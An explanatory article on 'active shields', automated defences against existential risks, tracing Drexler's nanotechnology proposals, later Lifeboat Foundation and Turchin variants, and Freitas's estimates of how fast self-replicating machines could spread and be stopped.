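# Active shields against existential technology risk: feasibility and the role of AI

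## What is an active shield?

An active shield is an automated defence that detects dangerous uses of technology and stops them before they spread. The term comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book by the American engineer Eric Drexler about machines that might one day build things molecule by molecule. Drexler worried chiefly that someone might release microscopic machines that copy themselves, either by accident or as a weapon. Nobody has yet built such machines or a shield against them. Later writers extended the idea to defences against engineered viruses, armed robots, asteroids and hostile artificial intelligence.

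Most of that later writing concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that preventing such risks should be humanity's first goal because people can repair other failures but not extinction, as Alexey Turchin recounts in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018). A defence that acts early therefore looks attractive, since police and courts do much of their work after a crime, which is of little use if the crime kills everyone.

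### Replicators and assemblers

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself from materials around it. Bacteria do this, and so do viruses inside a cell. Drexler expected engineers to build artificial replicators using molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical ability to build machines with control over the position of each atom. His central device was the assembler, a molecular machine that would follow a program to place molecules and build things, including more assemblers.

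*Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, the nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, compares the mature technology to an extremely precise 3D printer that could make almost any physically possible structure with little waste. It describes the technology as "likely still many years off", so a good deal of the discussion of shields concerns a threat that does not exist yet.

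An assembler's ability to copy itself makes it both valuable and dangerous. If assemblers can build more assemblers, goods become cheap and plentiful. But a self-copying machine that ran on ordinary matter outdoors, with no built-in limit, could turn the biosphere into copies of itself. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, later named this outcome global ecophagy, though most people know it as gray goo. The fear is much older than either name. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) find that writers voiced it in every decade from the 1910s onward, and they credit Drexler's book with the first discussion of safeguards for self-copying systems at the molecular scale.

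### Why Drexler wanted more than containment

Drexler worried more about theft and deliberate abuse than about accidents, because those would pit the designers against intelligent opponents. He expected the "leading force", his term for whichever state or group first obtains the decisive technology, to have little trouble making its own assemblers harmless and stable.

Drexler offered several ways to hold those opponents off. The leading force could give the public limited assemblers, which would make only what their programs allowed and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Scientists and hobbyists who needed more freedom could work through sealed laboratories. He pictured each laboratory as thumb-sized, with a working space inside no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors, a diamond shell and an incendiary charge would surround that space, and any attempt to break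 in or out would set off the charge and burn the contents. Only information could leave the laboratory. Limited assemblers outside could then build the designs that passed a public safety review. The leading force could also destroy its records of how it made the first assemblers, so that latecomers would have to work out for themselves how to build one.

Drexler saw all of this as a way to gain time. He thought the desire for power would eventually drive somebody to develop the technology independently. Only detailed policing of the whole world could prevent that indefinitely, and he considered such policing by anything like a modern government about as dangerous as what it was meant to prevent.

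Drexler also saw little promise in a negotiated ban. Nuclear weapons require particular isotopes of rare metals, which distinguishes making them from other industrial activity, so a treaty can define what it prohibits. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or commercial value, so there is no obvious place to stop. Inspectors can also count reactors and missiles because they are large, but replicators are microscopic, and Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough.

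In 1986 Drexler worried about that hacker but gave much more space to the Soviet Union. The argument now centres on small groups. Foresight Institute uses the phrase "small kills all" for the trend in which fewer and fewer people can cause more and more destruction. Building a nuclear weapon takes a large effort and special materials, whereas the tools for making DNA are getting cheaper and already have many ordinary uses. Turchin describes prevention as keeping dangerous actors away from dangerous technologies. Progress makes this harder because the technologies become cheaper and more powerful while more people become able to use them. If even a tiny share of those people want mass destruction, or are merely careless, deterring or persuading most people is not enough, and somebody or something has to stop the remaining attempts.

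### White blood cells instead of a wall

Drexler called hiding behind a wall or moving far away brittle defenses, because they work completely until something gets through and then give no protection at all. He granted that engineers could build a wall that would stop small replicators, but thought that no fixed wall would hold against "large-scale, organized malice".

His alternative was a population of nanomachines that would act somewhat like white blood cells, but would fight dangerous replicators of every kind as well as germs. He called this kind of automated defence an "active shield" to distinguish it from a fixed wall.

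The comparison with white blood cells illustrates several features of the design. White blood cells circulate through the tissue they protect, so a germ that gets past the skin still has to survive among them. Unlike a wall, they have to distinguish invaders from what belongs in the body, because an immune system that attacked both would kill the patient. They also act without waiting for orders, which matters if an invader multiplies faster than people can decide how to respond.

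The comparison leaves out one of Drexler's requirements, however. Most engineering has to cope with nature and clumsy users, but he wrote that a reliable active shield must cope with everything that intelligent opponents could design and build under the circumstances of the time. Informal accounts tend to omit this condition. In *Re: Active Shield Concepts*, a mailing-list reply to a puzzled reader of the book, Bradbury (1999) compared the shield to a car airbag and to a cloth that turns as strong as steel when something sharp presses on it, though he admitted that he had not looked at the passage in a while. The airbag is a good example of a device that senses and reacts, but Drexler's shield would also face opponents designing attacks to defeat it.

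### Sense, classify, decide, respond

Drexler divided a shield's work into three steps: sense, assess and act. Because assessment contains two different jobs, it helps to describe four steps instead. A shield must sense that something is happening, classify it, decide what to do about it, and respond.

Suppose someone releases a small quantity of replicators on a hillside, and these machines build copies of themselves from soil and dead leaves. Sensors throughout the ground detect particles that were not there the day before, and an hour later they detect more. The shield cannot identify the particles as a threat from these readings alone, because soil is full of things that multiply, nearly all of them harmless and many of them necessary.

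Classification means deciding what the sensors have detected. The particles might be ordinary bacteria multiplying quickly. They might be legal machines, such as assemblers that a company has licensed to clean up an oil spill and that will stop after a set number of copies. Or they might be replicators with no limit. The shield can miss a dangerous machine or flag a harmless one, and making the test stricter to avoid one error will usually increase the other. Biotechnology poses the same difficulty. Turchin asks how a control system could tell a scientist working on a safe viral vector (a virus altered to carry genes into cells) from one working on a dangerous flu virus. Better sensors alone might not be enough, since the equipment and much of the activity could look the same.

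The next step is to decide how to respond. Suppose the classifier gives a sixty per cent chance that the particles are unlimited replicators. The shield could take another sample, alert a human operator, or attack at once. Waiting allows time to gather more evidence but also lets the machines multiply, so the right choice depends on how fast they grow and how much harm a mistaken attack would do to the hillside. The classification alone doesn't settle that choice, so the shield needs either a rule written beforehand or a person in place to make the decision. Drexler's phrase "automated or semiautomated" allows either.

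During the response, defensive machines disable the replicators and call for reinforcements if there are too many to handle. They then have to check the area again, because a few surviving replicators could multiply again. A working shield would therefore cycle through all four functions continuously.

Other authors divide the process slightly differently. Foresight Institute speaks of monitoring, detecting and defending, and Turchin defines control as the ability to "monitor, envision and act". Dividing the process into four parts helps show where a particular proposal is weak. For example, a camera network with no means of acting provides only surveillance, and a weapon without a reliable classifier endangers everyone near it.

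### Two meanings of the term

Drexler used "active shield" in two senses, one in each of two consecutive chapters, and they are easy to run together.

In chapter 11, "active shield" means an immune system for the planet, with parts spread throughout the environment that destroy dangerous replicators wherever they appear.

In chapter 12, Drexler applied the term to a much more conventional kind of defence. The United States was then considering defences in space against Soviet missiles. He observed that almost any system able to destroy attacking missiles could also destroy the other side's defences, or blockade space to stop it from ever building any. An opponent would therefore have good reason to regard such a system as preparation for attack.

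Drexler proposed to remove the threat by restricting what the machine can do. If its sensors detected about a thousand missiles taking off, it would classify this as an attempted first strike and try to destroy them. Because it would fire only at massive flights of missiles, he argued, its owners could not use it for offence or for a blockade. The builders might even make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would have day-to-day command of it. He compared the result to a sea or a mountain range in earlier wars, which obstructed any attacker and threatened nobody. Although it would use lasers and homing projectiles, he declined to call it a weapons system because its role was so different. He then widened his definition to cover any such system "designed to protect without threatening".

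In chapter 11, "active shield" means a system that finds and stops dangerous things, while in chapter 12 it means a defence that cannot attack. A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. If a government filled its territory with defensive nanomachines that it could redirect against a neighbour, they would be an active shield only in the chapter 11 sense. The orbital missile defence is one only in the chapter 12 sense, because it does nothing about a replicator in the soil.

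Drexler hoped that active shields would have both properties. He thought that experience with the restricted kind of defence in space might teach lessons for every later shield. Foresight Institute also combines the two properties. It defines an active shield as a deployed "fabric" of systems that detect attacks and react to them through trustworthy mechanisms, and adds that any robotic enforcement must be verifiably for legitimate defence only. Its version is a multipolar shield, in which separately owned parts monitor one another as well as the outside world. Many other writers keep the task but say little about the restriction, so the phrase "active shield" does not necessarily mean a machine that cannot attack.

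### How the idea widened after 1986

The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, has the largest collection of shields. KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006) reported that the foundation launched its BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats programmes that August. It planned eleven more, including an AsteroidShield and an AntimatterShield. It has since listed an InternetShield against attacks on networks and the machines that depend on them, a NuclearShield, a ParticleAcceleratorShield against laboratory accidents, and a NeuroethicsShield against the abuse of drugs and devices that act on the brain.

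Much like Drexler, the Lifeboat Foundation reasons that slowing dangerous technologies is usually not feasible, so it wants to speed up defensive ones. It still supports giving up particular activities, such as publishing instructions for making dangerous viruses, where that can work. Biological threats feature prominently in proposals for active shields. In *BioShield*, Maurer quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's warning that the tools and knowledge for engineering a pathogen are already more widespread than those for building an atomic bomb.

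Lifeboat, however, uses "shield" to mean a programme for preventing some catastrophe, with or without a machine. *AIShield*, by Bach, Berleant and Potapov, proposes to protect against unfriendly AI by supporting research on friendly AI and building artificial minds with empathy. This plan has no sensors and no response, so it is not an active shield in either of Drexler's senses. Even NanoShield, which is closest to his original idea, did not start with hardware. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), the fund's first goal was to pay for a study by Freitas, and hardware such as orbiting laser platforms would come later. Freitas had preliminary evidence that building diamond structures atom by atom might be too unreliable at ordinary temperatures for microscopic replicators to pose an existential risk. The study was therefore about whether one version of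 the threat is physically possible.

Turchin kept closer to the idea of a working system but widened the range of threats. His one-page map, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (2014, revised until 2017), lists under "Active shields" geoengineering, an anti-asteroid shield, a nanoshield, a bioshield that would serve as a worldwide immune system, and a "worldwide AI-control system". The map does not make clear whether the last item is a system that controls AI or one that uses AI to control everything else. Geoengineering and asteroid defence differ from the other items because they face none of the intelligent opposition that Drexler considered central to the problem. They are probably easier for that reason, and success with them would be weak evidence that the other shields could work.

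In the 2018 article, Turchin also places active shields at the end of a sequence for controlling dangerous technology internationally. The sequence starts with research, followed by international law and then a global authority for preventing risks. Turchin likens active shields to a high-tech immune system that uses future technologies to control other technologies. Bans and video surveillance come earlier because governments can start on them with existing tools. The map puts the high-tech stage of defence between 2050 and 2100.

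## Why did Drexler think a shield could work?

Nobody can test an active shield against self-copying machines, because neither the shield nor the machines exist. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book, conceded that nobody could yet describe the threats or the shields with any accuracy. But he thought one could know that something is possible without knowing how to do it, and he argued only for the possibility. The argument has four premises:

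1. Living things already defend themselves against replicators, so physics allows such a defence.
2. A defender fights on home ground, with stockpiles, local knowledge and allies.
3. The leading force can stop its rivals from arming, so attackers have only what they can gather in secret.
4. Contests between threats and shields in sealed laboratories can find the least defence that reliably wins.

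Drexler concluded that a shield could protect people and the biosphere from "the worst that a fistful of loose replicators can do". He also drew a bolder conclusion, that engineers might build a shield against every physically possible threat. Because this also depends on automated engineering that works a million times faster than people, the four premises can at most support the first conclusion.

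### The evidence from living things

Drexler pointed out that molecular machines have held off molecular replicators through a billion-year arms race. Bacteria use restriction enzymes to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and animals use antibodies and white blood cells. He added human examples, such as police against criminals, armies against invaders and courts against powerful institutions. Because these cases differ so much, he inferred that successful defence depends on general principles and has little to do with any particular technology. He also asked why defence should fail, since similar systems face each other in each of these conflicts and the attacker has no obvious advantage.

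Defence often fails, as Drexler admitted in half a sentence. Infections kill millions of people every year, and whenever one army wins a war, another loses it. The evidence from living species is also biased, because it includes only the lineages whose defences held well enough. Similarly, the biosphere's survival for a billion years is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if some replicator had once eaten everything, nobody would be here to record it.

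Still, a biased sample is enough to show that defence is possible. One working immune system shows that molecular machines can beat molecular replicators, no matter how many other immune systems failed. But we can't estimate a success rate from it, and a shield against extinction would need a very high one. A species can survive an epidemic that kills half its members, and a body routinely replaces lost cells, but a civilisation that loses once to an unlimited replicator may have no survivors.

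That last comparison is a little unfair to Drexler. For a planetary immune system, losing a hillside is like a body losing a cell. A shield with parts everywhere could lose a valley and still contain the outbreak at the next ridge, if it detected the outbreak in time.

Designed weapons pose a harder problem for the analogy, because evolution produced both sides of the biological contest. A germ that kills all its hosts tends to die out with them, and it can change only in small steps from its ancestors. A weapons designer has neither limit, and Drexler himself expected that people could make replicators tougher and more voracious than any modern pest. He answered that shields would come out of the same kind of design process as the weapons, so neither side would have a better method of invention. That seems right, but the defender would still have the harder job. Drexler wrote in the same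 chapter that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system to stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, so he expected a dangerous period before any shield was ready.

### Home ground

Drexler listed the defender's advantages as prepared positions, detailed local knowledge, stockpiled resources and abundant allies. For example, once an immune system recognises a germ, it can mobilise the whole body. He thought these advantages were basic enough to apply to any technology, and added that a shield could act while someone was still amassing weapons.

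Most of the defender's advantages only matter once the defender recognizes the attack. Until then the stockpile does nothing, and the attacker chooses the time and place. In Drexler's own scenario, the attacker gathers resources in secret "within the protected territory". Someone who lives there also knows the place, can prepare positions, and can use the soil and leaves that the shield protects as supplies.

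*Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, an essay on runaway replicators, describes machines that spread through the biomass before they start to destroy it, so that the speed of an advancing front no longer limits the damage. The essay therefore calls for an immune system that is already in place and can detect stealthy replication even at very low concentration. Until the sensors found such machines, the replicators and the immune system would occupy the same areas.

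Only one part of the home-ground argument holds up, which is the defenders' head start in numbers. The shield's owners can put its machines in place years ahead, whereas a secret attacker starts with a few machines and has to multiply them among the defenders. This advantage would be decisive if the defenders could destroy replicators faster than the replicators copied themselves, but it depends on the attacker's force staying small.

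### The leading force

Drexler did not claim to know who would win an arms race between several powers with assemblers. He expected no such race to happen, because whoever got assemblers first would gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. They could copy their assemblers into abundance within days, duplicate existing weapons in better materials, and immediately build whatever they had designed and simulated before the tools to build it existed. If the outcome of a race looked doubtful, the leading force would probably use this advantage to keep everyone else from catching up. The shield would then do something like police work, and would never have to withstand "the resources of half a continent or half a solar system".

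His next chapter makes this hard to believe. There Drexler rejected suppressing dangerous research by force because it would mean conquering and occupying hostile nuclear powers. He also doubted that the democracies could achieve a breakthrough in secret, since too many people would have to work on it for too many years. The Soviet leadership would learn of the effort, fear a decisive weapon, and might attack while it still could. He nevertheless urged the democracies to keep a comfortable lead and to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. It is hard to see how a leading force could avoid that threat and also make sure that nobody inside that territory armed.

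The two chapters may be consistent if they describe different periods. The objections to conquest apply before the breakthrough, while the rivals' nuclear weapons still deter. Afterwards, the leading force might be able to disarm its rivals without a nuclear war. This is the most charitable reading, and Drexler may have intended it, but it makes the last months before the breakthrough the most dangerous, because a rival would still be able to strike and would have the strongest reason to do so.

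Later work from Drexler's circle gives the premise little support. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler co-wrote, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, a hostile Europe is second, the United States is catching up, and all sides have secret military programmes. Strategists in the scenario simulate wars fought with the new technology and are shaken by the results. In a paper archived by the Foresight Institute, Mark Gubrud argued that one-sided "peace through strength" set a course for the next world war. He thought the alternative, arms control with verification and collective security, would require unprecedented restraint and would be prone to collapse if nations kept threatening each other with force.

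The Foresight Institute's multipolar version of the shield has no single dominant power, partly because rivals who feared a takeover might attack first. If one part of the shield goes rogue, the other parts must be able to gather enough force to counter it. This version doesn't need a conqueror, but it loses the advantage Drexler gained by assuming a dominant power, since the rogue part might belong to a state with a large share of the world's resources.

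Drexler's emphasis has also changed. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025), which is about AI rather than assemblers, argues that persistent uncertainty about the technology makes pursuing global dominance risky and favours cooperative stability.

A leading force would help less against replicators than against armies, even if it did everything Drexler expected. Drexler wrote that destroying all life with replicators would require only "a single speck made of ordinary elements", so an attacker could work from a basement. An attacker with few resources would still be handicapped, because they could do less testing, would probably have a worse design, and could release the machines in fewer places at once. Those handicaps would matter a good deal, but only if the shield worked reasonably well.

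### Contests in sealed laboratories

Drexler proposed a small-scale arms race to find out how good a shield has to be. Engineers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design programs would submit threats and shields to compete against one another in his sealed laboratories. The most promising shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space. His model for the competition was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had evolved successful fleets for a naval war game.

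If a shield wins 1,000 contests in a row, and real attacks resemble the ones in the contests, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the shield would lose fewer than about three times in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million straight wins. With fast machines in an arena no wider than a human hair, running three million contests might be quite feasible.

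The contest may miss new kinds of attack, because an attacker who has thought of one has every reason to keep it out. It would also take place in a space the width of a hair, which can hold millions of assemblers but not a forest. A shield that destroyed everything unfamiliar could win every round there and then kill the life in the soil outdoors, unless the organisers also put harmless things in the arena and penalised attacks on them. Drexler's larger laboratories and space habitats would help, but building a habitat similar enough to the Earth to settle the matter would be an enormous project.

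The laboratories keep matter in but let information out, including the design of any replicator that beats every known shield. Open contests would therefore reveal the best weapons anyone had thought of. The defenders would see the same designs, and could prepare an answer to each weapon before anyone outside was able to build it. That is a good reason to hold the contests early, while the leading force still controls all the unrestricted assemblers, but it also means that the safety of the contests depends on that control.

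### Redundancy and the bridge

A shield that won every contest could still break down. Drexler's answer was redundancy, or having more parts than the job requires, which he explained with a bridge. The bridge needs five cables to stand. Each cable breaks about once a year, at random, and a crew takes a day to replace it. With six cables, the bridge falls only if a second cable breaks on the same day as the first. Drexler put the bridge's expected life at about ten years with six cables, more than ten million years with ten, and more than ten thousand times the age of the Earth with fifteen.

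The web edition of the book carries a note of an error in these figures. The correct ones favour his point even more. Write p for the daily chance that a given cable breaks, which is 1/365. Six cables make 15 different pairs, so the chance that exactly two break on the same day is 15p²(1 − p)⁴. Adding the much smaller chances of three or more breaks gives about 0.000112 a day, or one collapse in roughly 8,900 days. The expected life is therefore about 24 years. (Counting every pair twice would give about 12 years, which may be how Drexler arrived at ten.)

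All of this assumes that the cables fail independently. Now suppose that something, such as an earthquake, breaks all of them at once on one day in 10,000. Such an event is 27 times rarer than the failure of any given cable. But extra cables don't protect against it, so the bridge cannot be expected to last longer than 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

| Cables (five needed) | Expected life, independent failures only | Expected life with the shared cause added |
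|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 years | 13 years |
| 7 | 3,800 years | 27 years |
| 10 | 31 billion years | 27 years |
| 15 | 3 × 10²² years | 27 years |

The seventh cable is well worth adding, but the eighth makes the bridge hardly any safer. For the bridge to last even Drexler's ten million years, the builders would have to make the shared cause of failure rarer than one day in 3.6 billion, and nobody could confirm a rate that low by observing bridges.

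The collapse of the Silver Bridge in 1967 supports Drexler's case for redundancy. The bridge hung from chains with only two steel bars per link. Gazendam (2026) explains in *Built (#19/2026)* that other suspension bridges of its time used woven cables or four to six bars per link. A crack grew in one bar for nearly four decades, and when that bar broke, the design had no backup to keep the bridge standing.

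The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico had spare cables, and two of its cables failed in 2020. The engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti (2020) then warned that if one of the three original cables left at one tower failed, the other two would be loaded to their minimum breaking strength or beyond. The platform fell within weeks. In Drexler's bridge, a broken cable doesn't change the chance of the next break, but at Arecibo each break put more load on the remaining cables. Aircraft engines don't carry one another's load, but a single hazard can affect all of them. The sociologist John Downer opens a paper on the limits of redundancy with a Boeing 747 that began losing power from all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 because of volcanic ash.

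A shield made by assemblers would be an extreme case of shared design. Drexler expected assemblers to build components with almost no atoms out of place, making them uniform. This would remove most of the random flaws that make one cable break before another, but any weakness in one component would be in all of them. An intelligent opponent would search for such a weakness rather than wait for a rare chance failure. If the opponent found a replicator that one sensor misidentified as a soil bacterium, every sensor of that design would misidentify it, so adding more of them would not help.

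Drexler recognized that a dozen redundant parts do no good if they share a fatal design error. He recommended thorough testing and design diversity, which means doing the same job with several different designs. He suggested that engineers who want a reliable link between two islands should build two well-separated bridges of different designs, then add a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports. He also cited researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had several programmers solve the same problem independently and then had the programs vote on the answer.

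Using different designs makes total failure much less likely. Suppose two differently designed shields could each protect the world alone, and each suffers its own fatal flaw on one day in 10,000. If engineers could repair a flaw within a day, both shields would be down together only about once in 270,000 years. But redesigning a worldwide shield would take longer than replacing a cable, and if each repair took a year, both would be down together about once in 400 years. Anything that disabled both designs at once would make total failure more frequent still. For example, two teams that work from the same description of the threat can misjudge it in the same way. The separately owned parts of a multipolar shield might be more diverse, as long as the owners don't all buy from the same supplier.

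Voting raises a further difficulty because a shield, unlike a bridge, can fail by attacking something harmless as well as by letting a threat through. Suppose a shield combines ten designs, each of which raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If any one design can attack by itself, the shield will attack something harmless about one day in 100. If a majority must agree, false attacks become very rare, but a replicator that fools half of the designs gets through.

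## How fast would a shield have to stop self-replicating machines?

Replicators start small and multiply, so the time a shield has to act depends on how fast they copy themselves and how early it detects them. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made a first attempt to quantify both. He concluded that every attack he examined would give enough warning for a defence, provided that someone was monitoring for it. His equations can give a defender anywhere from half a minute to many months, depending on the assumptions.

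### Growth without limits

Freitas began with replicators that have all the food and space they need. If M₀ is their starting mass and τ is the replication time, their mass after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

In Freitas's model, the mass of the machines grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each replication time, because he assumes that each part of a half-built machine starts work as soon as it is finished. If new machines can't start work until they are complete, the mass only doubles in each replication time, and reaching a given mass takes about 44 per cent longer.

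Robert Freitas estimated that the simplest replicator able to eat living matter would have about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and 23 per cent of that is carbon, so machines made mostly of carbon could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. One device would need about 76 replication times to grow to that mass.

The replication time is a guess. Drexler calculated that a general-purpose molecular factory could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. Freitas thought that a machine built only to copy itself might need 100 seconds. He treated one second as an extreme that was probably out of reach, because the machine's arms would have to move so fast that they would overheat and make mistakes. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to replicate.

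| Replication time | One device to whole biosphere | Time left if detected at one tonne | Time left if detected at one gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 76 seconds | 28 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 100 seconds | 2.1 hours | 46 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 1,000 seconds | 21 hours | 7.7 hours | 12 hours |

At 100 seconds, the whole process takes about 7,600 seconds. The machines spend the first 80 minutes reaching one tonne and the last 46 minutes consuming everything else. A sensor that can detect a gram instead of a tonne gives the defenders only 23 more minutes. If they detect a tonne and spend ten minutes confirming it, they face about 400 tonnes. After half an hour, they face 66 million tonnes. No committee could act that quickly, and a human operator could do little more than approve a response prepared years before.

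### Distance and the number of release sites

Replicators also have to reach the material they consume. Freitas assumed that tiny machines could travel at most ten metres a second, roughly the average wind speed, so an outbreak from one site would take about a month to cover the Earth. In 7,600 seconds it would have spread only 76 kilometres. Stripping a region that size would be a terrible disaster but not an extinction, and defenders would have weeks to stop the machines from spreading further.

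An attacker can get around this limit by starting in many places. The time to cover the Earth falls with the square root of the number of evenly spaced sites, so 10,000 sites cut it to about six hours and a million sites to about 40 minutes. By the same formula, distance no longer limits the spread of a machine that copies itself every 100 seconds once there are around 90,000 sites. Freitas imagined aircraft scattering the machines like leaflets. Somebody working in a basement could not do that, so a fast attack of this kind requires more resources, and preparing it might expose the attacker.

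The two-phase attack in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* needs no aircraft because the machines first drift for several weeks, using only one in every thousand trillion of the biosphere's carbon atoms. By Freitas's figure for the biosphere's carbon, that is about one kilogram of machines for the whole planet. They then multiply where they are and consume the rest in about 50 doublings, or 90 minutes. A detection limit of one tonne means something different here, because a tonne of replicators in one valley is a heap of foreign matter, while a tonne spread across the Earth's surface is about two milligrams per square kilometre.

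### Energy, scarce elements and waste heat

Living matter provides replicators with fuel as well as carbon. The plants on a typical square metre of land hold about ten times as much chemical energy as the sun can deliver there in a working day. Energy may still run short near the end, because the diamond that the machines would make stores more energy than the plants it comes from.

Some elements, such as sulphur, are scarcer. The published designs that Freitas examined contain up to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, whereas the human body contains about 0.2 per cent. This shortage could make replication up to 41 times slower, stretching two hours to three and a half days. But it is a weak safeguard, because a designer who knows about it can look for a design that avoids it.

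Freitas based his analysis mostly on heat. Building things atom by atom releases waste heat, and he adopted Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product for designs not optimized for efficiency. Machines that work too fast would boil or burn the material they feed on. To avoid detection, they would have to work much more slowly still.

The calculation is a heat budget for the planet. In Freitas's model, the Earth radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more when it is 4°C warmer, so replicators can release heat at that rate without warming it further. That is roughly a thousand times the power that people generated when he wrote. He multiplied 100 megajoules by the mass of all living things to get 5 × 10²³ joules, and dividing by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. He chose 4°C because he considered it close to the warming that climate scientists would notice at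 once. Applying the same method to other temperatures and efficiencies gives these times for the final round of replication:

| Warming | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 39°C | 46 days | 5 days | 67 minutes |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The 20-month estimate looks too long. Drexler's 100 megajoules apply to each kilogram of finished machine, but the machines can make up at most 23 per cent of the mass by which Freitas multiplied that figure. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas estimated that burning the entire biosphere like wood would release about 10²³ joules. Machines that live off the biosphere cannot release more heat than that, and any sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway. With 10²³ joules, the same budget gives about four months for the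 whole process.

Heat also does nothing to slow the early stages. Freitas worked through a case in which the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds and warm the planet by no more than 19°C. Heat limits their growth only once they weigh 50 million tonnes, which is 0.001 per cent of the biosphere. If they did not have to travel, they could grow from one tonne to that mass in half an hour. The last 17 doublings would then take about seven months by his figures, or about three weeks if the total heat is 10²³ joules. Defenders would therefore have about half an hour to stop the outbreak while it was small, and weeks or months to fight it after that.

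### Detection and countermeasures

Freitas wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface continuously in infrared, both to keep an inventory of living matter and to find unexplained hot spots. This suits a fast outbreak at one site, where the heat is concentrated. If machines consumed the plants on a square metre of typical land within five minutes, they would release heat several hundred times faster than full sunlight delivers it to the same area. A satellite would almost certainly detect this, but it would have to distinguish it from a forest fire. For slower or better hidden machines, he proposed monitoring greenhouse gases, imaging the surface at many wavelengths, and sampling soil, water and air directly.

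He also considered replicators that first grow on nonliving material. "Gray plankton" would feed on methane and dissolved carbon at the seabed. Freitas calculated that existing instruments could detect their heat once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes, before they had used a billionth of the available carbon. At the 1,000-second replication time he assumed, however, they could grow a billionfold in under six hours if nothing else slowed them down. "Gray lichens", which would build themselves from rock using sunlight, are much less urgent because they would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of life on land.

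Freitas's most detailed defence deals with "gray dust", airborne replicators that live on carbon dioxide and sunlight. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, the dust would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after 2.0 days. Instruments that detect a 1 per cent change would therefore give about three and a half hours' warning. Freitas proposed to filter the whole atmosphere through a net with holes 460 nanometres wide, carried in pieces by some 4.4 × 10²² small, non-replicating robots. The robots would weigh 88,000 tonnes, or 88 kilograms at each of a million launch sites, about one per town.

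One sweep would take about 24 hours, so the sky would go dark before the first sweep ended. Better dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, but that would still leave only about 14 hours. Freitas was instead counting on the dust to cut off its own power once it blocks the sun. It would then stop growing exponentially and need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, and the net could plausibly clear it in that time. He also suggested a much larger net that might filter the atmosphere in about 15 minutes.

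For a direct fight between machines, Freitas gave a simple condition. Suppose a defender needs a time d to find and disable one replicator, and a replicator needs a time τ to copy itself. The defenders can hold the population steady if

mass of defenders ≥ (d/τ) × mass of replicators

Here d is the time a defender takes to find and destroy a replicator of its own mass, and τ is the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If d is 10 seconds and τ is 100 seconds, one tonne of defenders can hold back ten tonnes of replicators. Freitas expected d to be much smaller than τ, because breaking a complex machine takes less time and energy than building one. But d includes search time. If finding each replicator takes an hour, the defenders need about 36 times the replicators' mass, and they need it where the replicators are.

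Whether the defenders should also copy themselves depends on how quickly the required mass of them has to appear. Freitas argued that surveillance, stockpiles and factories making non-replicating defenders should be enough. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Ray Kurzweil agreed for the early stages but expected that defenders would eventually have to multiply on the spot, as immune cells do.

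Defending against hidden attacks takes the most effort. Freitas calculated that inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, at 100 seconds per cell, would take a patrol of 10²¹ robots with a total volume of about 1,000 cubic metres. They would use 10 gigawatts, about 0.1 per cent of the power humanity generated at the time. He estimated that they would find one milligram of replicators in a redwood tree within a tenth of a second. Kurzweil's drifting machines would be tens of thousands of times sparser, but on the same assumptions the patrol would still find the first one in the tree in an hour or so. The patrol would work very well against hidden replicators if someone could build it and each robot could recognise a replicator.

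In 2006 Michael Vassar and Freitas wrote the NanoShield proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, partly in response to this analysis. The foundation associated the programme with the orbiting laser platforms and with huge curtains of "utility fog", a proposed swarm of tiny robots that link together to form a barrier.

### Finney's objections and Bradbury's replies

Hal Finney, a programmer in the same mailing-list discussions as Bradbury, replied to the paper within weeks in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He praised Freitas for bringing numbers to a vague debate but thought they did not support such a calm conclusion. He called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes that the replicators try to stay hidden until they have eaten everything. He argued that people would notice the destruction of a city like New York well before they noticed 4°C of warming. Bradbury, who had reviewed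 drafts of the paper, agreed and replied that it was meant to set general limits.

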